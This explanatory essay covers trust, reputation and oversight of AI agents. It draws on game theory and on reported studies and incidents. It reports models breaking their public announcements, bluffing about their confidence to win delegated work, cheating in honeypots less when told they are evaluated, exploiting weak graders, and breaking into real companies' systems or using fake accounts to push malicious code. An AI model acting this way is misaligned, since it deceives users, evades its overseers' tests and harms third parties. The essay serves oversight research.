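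If everyone knows which round is the last, the argument seems to fail. Customers expect cheating in the last round and refuse to deal, so the party has nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and so on back to the first. In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that this need not happen if customers think the party might be the kind that never cheats. A calculating party then gains by imitating that kind, often until close to the end.

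Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson proved a limit to such imitation in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (2004). When customers see only noisy signs of what a party did, a calculating party cannot permanently maintain a reputation for conduct that would not be in its interest if customers knew its true nature. Suppose a customer is 99% sure that a vendor always works carefully, and that careful work fails 5% of the time and careless work 20%. One failure lowers the customer's confidence only to 96%, whereas it would lower the confidence of a customer who was 50% sure to 20%. A vendor with an excellent reputation therefore loses little by working carelessly, and starts to do so. But the failures accumulate, and after about 33 careless jobs the customer will typically be no more than 50% sure.

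The theorem concerns the very long run, and a reputation can last for years before it fades. The theorem also assumes that the party's nature never changes. A vendor that regularly replaces its models gives customers new reasons for doubt, so it keeps some incentive to prove itself.

### Whether a model has anything to lose

The future income from a commercial AI system goes to the vendor, even after the vendor replaces the model. But the vendor does not approve each action the model takes, and a model that will be retired next month gains nothing by behaving well until then. An agent without memory between tasks would have no record that its score had fallen.

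Some models might have goals beyond their current task. Behaving well under observation could help such a model avoid retraining or gain permissions. Its good conduct would then last only as long as it served those goals, as with the exploiting strategy in Perret and colleagues' simulations.

The best reply to this worry is that a model may behave well without having a stake. Training strengthens the kinds of output that trainers reward, and the model may keep producing them whether or not a reward follows. An eBay seller who is honest for the sake of future sales loses that incentive before leaving, but a model that is honest out of trained habit has no reason to change as its retirement approaches, so its record remains good evidence until then. The reviewing team can look for a change by comparing the agent's failure rate before and after it could have learned that it would be replaced.

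Trained habits can be narrow, however. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, put groups of five language-model agents through ten rounds of various games. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, made a non-binding public announcement of what it would do, and then acted. Claude Opus 4.6 kept its word all 1,000 times in a game where everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort in the group, but broke it 61.9% of the time in a game where somebody had to volunteer to bear a cost. GPT-5.2's rate of breaking its word ranged from 15.3% to 96.7% across the six games.

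An overseer who saw an agent keep all of 1,000 promises could use the bound for spotless records to conclude, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below 0.3%. That conclusion would have been badly wrong for the volunteering game. The overseer would have needed a separate score for each kind of incentive the agent faces, as well as for each kind of work.

Models also changed their behavior during a game. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Claude broke every announcement in the first round, 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% after that. In the volunteering game, GPT-5.2 went from breaking 10% of its announcements to more than 30% within four rounds. These patterns fit agents that adjust to their payoffs, though Shi and colleagues caution that habits triggered by the prompt's wording could produce similar patterns. Breaking an announcement sometimes helped the whole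 group, as when agents using Llama-4-Maverick in the restaurant game usually announced an expensive order and then chose a cheap one.

### The Confidence Game

An agent can also protect its standing through what it reports about itself. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, analyse a user who decides, task by task, whether to delegate to an AI agent. If she does a task herself, she always succeeds but spends effort *e*. If she delegates, she pays a smaller fee *c*, and the agent may fail. A completed task is worth *r* to her. The agent collects the fee whenever she delegates, whether or not it succeeds. With illustrative values of *r* = 100, *e* = 40 and *c* = 10, the payoffs are:

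| | User | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| User does the task herself | 60 | 0 |
| User delegates and the agent succeeds | 90 | 10 |
| User delegates and the agent fails | −10 | 10 |

Delegating is worthwhile when the chance of success exceeds 1 − (*e* − *c*)/*r*, which is 0.70 here. Only the agent knows that chance. Suppose 60% of tasks are easy for it, with a 90% chance of success, and the rest are hard, with a 30% chance. Before the user decides, the agent reports either high or low confidence. An honest agent always reports truthfully, while a strategic agent reports whatever brings in the most fees over time. The user does not know which kind of agent she is dealing with or how often tasks are easy for it, and she sees how it performs only if she delegates.

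If she believed that all agents reported honestly, she would delegate whenever an agent reported high confidence. A strategic agent could then claim high confidence on a hard task and collect the fee. If it failed, she would blame bad luck, since honest agents also fail at 10% of easy tasks. The agent would bluff because it would lose nothing by doing so. Honest reporting is therefore not an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player would gain by changing alone). Arghal and colleagues prove this for each round of a two-round game.

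A user who expects bluffing may still delegate. If half of all agents are honest and the strategic ones bluff on every hard task, 75% of high reports come from easy tasks. The agent then succeeds at 75% of the tasks she delegates, which is above the 70% she needs. If only a fifth of agents are honest, the agent's success rate would fall to 69%, and she does better to ignore the reports and do everything herself.

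In the first round, the agent has to weigh the current fee against the next one. Let δ be the weight it gives to the current fee and 1 − δ the weight it gives to the next. If a failure would cost it the user's trust, a bluff on a hard task gains δ × *c* and has a 0.7 chance of losing (1 − δ) × *c*. The agent bluffs on every hard task when:

δ > 0.7 × (1 − δ)

This happens when δ is above about 0.41. A more patient agent bluffs on only some hard tasks, but an agent whose reputation is strong enough to survive a failure bluffs on every hard task, however patient it is. A better reputation can therefore make an agent's reports less honest, for much the same reason that Cripps and colleagues' vendor cuts corners.

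Agents can also understate their confidence. An agent that reports low confidence can avoid a damaging failure, because the user then does the task herself and doesn't see how the agent would have done. In equilibrium, strategic agents understate their confidence on easy tasks only if the user believes that fewer than half of all agents are honest. When they do, they also overstate their confidence on some hard tasks.

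### How a language model played it

Arghal and colleagues had a language model play the agent and told it how likely it was to succeed at each task. Any false report therefore came from the incentives rather than from the model misjudging its ability. They ran 100 versions of the game, varying the user's beliefs and the weight on the current fee.

When the model had information that it would probably fail a task, it still reported high confidence 56% of the time. On tasks that it would probably complete, it reported high confidence 98% of the time. In the versions where theory predicts a bluff on every hard task, it bluffed on 72% of them, partly because its forecasts were too pessimistic. On average it estimated a 68% chance that the user would accept a high report when she was certain to accept, and it overestimated how much a failure would damage its reputation. In about 95% of cases it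 chose the report with the best expected outcome under its own forecasts, so it would probably have bluffed more if those forecasts had been more accurate.

In another test, the model answered real multiple-choice mathematics questions and estimated its chances of being right. Outside the game, its average confidence was 82% and its accuracy was 73%. Inside the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 points to 19. When the model reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game but 74% inside.

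The illustrative payoffs show how this can hurt the user. She earns 60 per task without an agent, and an average of 72 with an honest one. If every agent bluffs on every hard task and she believes the reports, she delegates everything and earns 56. If she sees through the bluffing, she stops delegating and earns 60. That is still 12 less than with an honest agent, because she can no longer use the reports to tell easy tasks from hard ones.

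Using the model's measured behaviour, Arghal and colleagues estimate that a user who believes the reports loses 68% of what she would have gained from an honest agent. A user who knew exactly how the agent distorted its reports could recover only 29% of that loss. If every agent is strategic, a trusting user needs more than 64% of them to be highly able before she does better than she would with no agent. Even if all of them are highly able, she loses 36% of the potential gain.

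In the experiment, the model played a role in which fees were the payoff, and a formula stood in for the user. The results show that a language model can respond to such an incentive, but not how often deployed agents face one. Arghal and colleagues suggest that developers may create such incentives unintentionally, because training on human approval can reward flattery and manipulation.

The result matters for any overseer who uses an agent's stated confidence to decide what to check, as Chatrath and colleagues' method does. If training rewards the agent for getting work through without review, its confidence may become less informative once the overseer relies on it. The overseer can detect this by checking some high-confidence work at random. The overseer should also let the agent attempt a few low-confidence tasks under supervision to find out whether it can do them.

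### The common-behaviour condition

TRAVOS depends on a condition that its designers call common behaviour, which requires a party to act the same way whoever is dealing with it. Let B(a, j) be the probability that party *j* does what it should when dealing with *a*, and B(b, j) the same probability when it deals with *b*. A record that *b* collected is valid for *a* only if:

B(a, j) = B(b, j)

For an AI system, *b* could be the people who test a model before release, and *a* could be the people who use it afterwards. The condition can then fail even if nobody lies or makes a mistake, because the model may recognise the tests and behave differently in them. Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, correct or not, that it is being tested.

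Awareness alone does not make the test results wrong. Suppose a model believes it is being tested in a share *t* of tests and a share *u* of real tasks. Its success rate is *g* when it believes this and *h* when it does not. If nothing else differs between tests and real work, the error in the test score is:

success rate in tests − success rate in deployment = (t − u) × (g − h)

The error is zero if the model suspects a test equally often in both settings, or if suspecting a test doesn't change its behavior. An overseer therefore needs to know how often the model suspects a test and how that suspicion changes its behavior.

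### How often models suspect a test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models from several developers before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and might also consider it during real work. OpenAI has also found that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

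The trend also affects monitoring after release. Developers commonly have a second AI system review an agent's actions and the reasoning text it writes while planning them. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's post, concludes that many of the properties that let such monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

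A model can suspect that it is being tested without writing so. Anthropic therefore had an AI investigator examine Mythos 5.2's internal states in transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the internal signs of awareness were connected to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

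The 43% and the 96% come from different tests and measure different things. A model may often consider that it is being tested but act on that thought less often. Neither figure measures whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The blogger cheema makes this criticism of Anthropic's published results and argues that Anthropic should aim for evaluation invariance, where a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. In the formula, that would make *g* equal to *h*.

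### What models do differently

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on whether models cheat less when told they are being evaluated. The experiment used a honeypot, a test environment that offers the model an obvious chance to cheat. In some runs, a line was added to the prompt to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it.

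Suppose Fable 5.2 believed it was being tested in 96% of tests but only 10% of real tasks, and cheated at the rates that the experiment found. By the formula, its test score would be about 0.92, but its success rate in deployment would be only 0.69. This is only an illustration, because the figure for real tasks is invented, and the calculation assumes that AISI's figure measures belief and that conduct in one honeypot is typical.

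The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The added line may also have worked partly as a hint to behave. But results from other tasks support the concern. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across a set of honeypots, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. Yet it still exploited a flawed coding task that was not designed as a honeypot, and it seemed to overclaim and take advantage of weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did. An overseer who scored both models on honeypots alone would have overestimated how much more honest Fable 5.2 was.

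A model can also behave worse because it believes a situation is a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. In such cases *g* is lower than *h*, and the tests would make the model look more reckless than it is in work it knows to be real. A deployed model could still behave this recklessly if it mistook real work for a simulation.

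It is hard to establish why a model behaves better, even after a detailed investigation. In a separate AISI test, the institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of the test.

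The same doubt applies to Mythos 5.2's much better results in the weakened sandbox. Those results are a good guide to the model's conduct in deployment if training changed its dispositions, but they may make it look far safer than it is if it merely recognises more tests.

An overseer could respond by counting only the tests in which the model showed no sign of suspicion. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure but shows suspicion in 96% of them. From the remaining 40, the overseer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 7%, compared with 0.3% if all 1,000 counted. Even the 7% limit is optimistic if the model is sometimes suspicious without showing it. The 40 tests may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as being easier.

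This problem affects the reviewing team's own records less, because the changes it picks at random after submission are representative of the ones it leaves unread. The main gap in those records is situations that almost never arise in real work, such as a chance to steal a customer's data without being caught. An overseer usually has to stage those situations, and they are the ones a model has most reason to find suspicious.

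### Evidence other than a record

Making tests resemble deployment reduces the difference between *t* and *u*. AIAIAI.FYI's summary of OpenAI's findings advises software builders to use realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal to a model that it is being tested. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, and uses auditing agents to look for misbehaviour. Transcripts of real use are especially valuable because nothing has to be simulated, but serious failures in them may be rare. After its security incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, most of them from tests and training, and found no other cases as severe as the four it had disclosed.

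Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could help measure the difference between *g* and *h*. Anthropic's investigators used it to find a model's unstated awareness of being tested. Researchers can also weaken the internal signals linked to that awareness and see whether the model behaves differently, though this may disturb other parts of its processing. Because this evidence comes from inside the model, it does not depend on the model behaving the same way in tests as elsewhere. It has its own error rates, so a judge that reads internal signals needs checking, as a judge of code does.

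An overseer can also check whether the model could cause serious harm if it tried. If it could not, the overseer can rely on it for some purposes without knowing how well it would behave unobserved. A model could still distort tests of its ability by deliberately underperforming.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that misalignment in its models is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. It cites the track record of earlier Anthropic models as evidence that the new ones do not have severe hidden misalignment. It also relies on an assessment of the new models' alignment, on limits to what they could do covertly, and on monitoring and other safeguards. It lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. METR (2026) had warned in March, in its review of an earlier Anthropic report on Opus 4.6, that such awareness might weaken the alignment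 assessment.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give METR's best guess in October, which was that the risk was indeed low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

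The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

A simplified calculation shows why it matters which evidence supports the conclusion. Suppose an overseer can say only that there is at most a 20% chance that a model is seriously misaligned. If it is, there is a 1% chance that it is able to cause a catastrophe, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. The overall risk is then at most:

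0.20 × 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.001

If the next model behaves as well in every test but has a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, the limit rises to 0.05. The risk could be fifty times higher even though the two models have identical trust scores.
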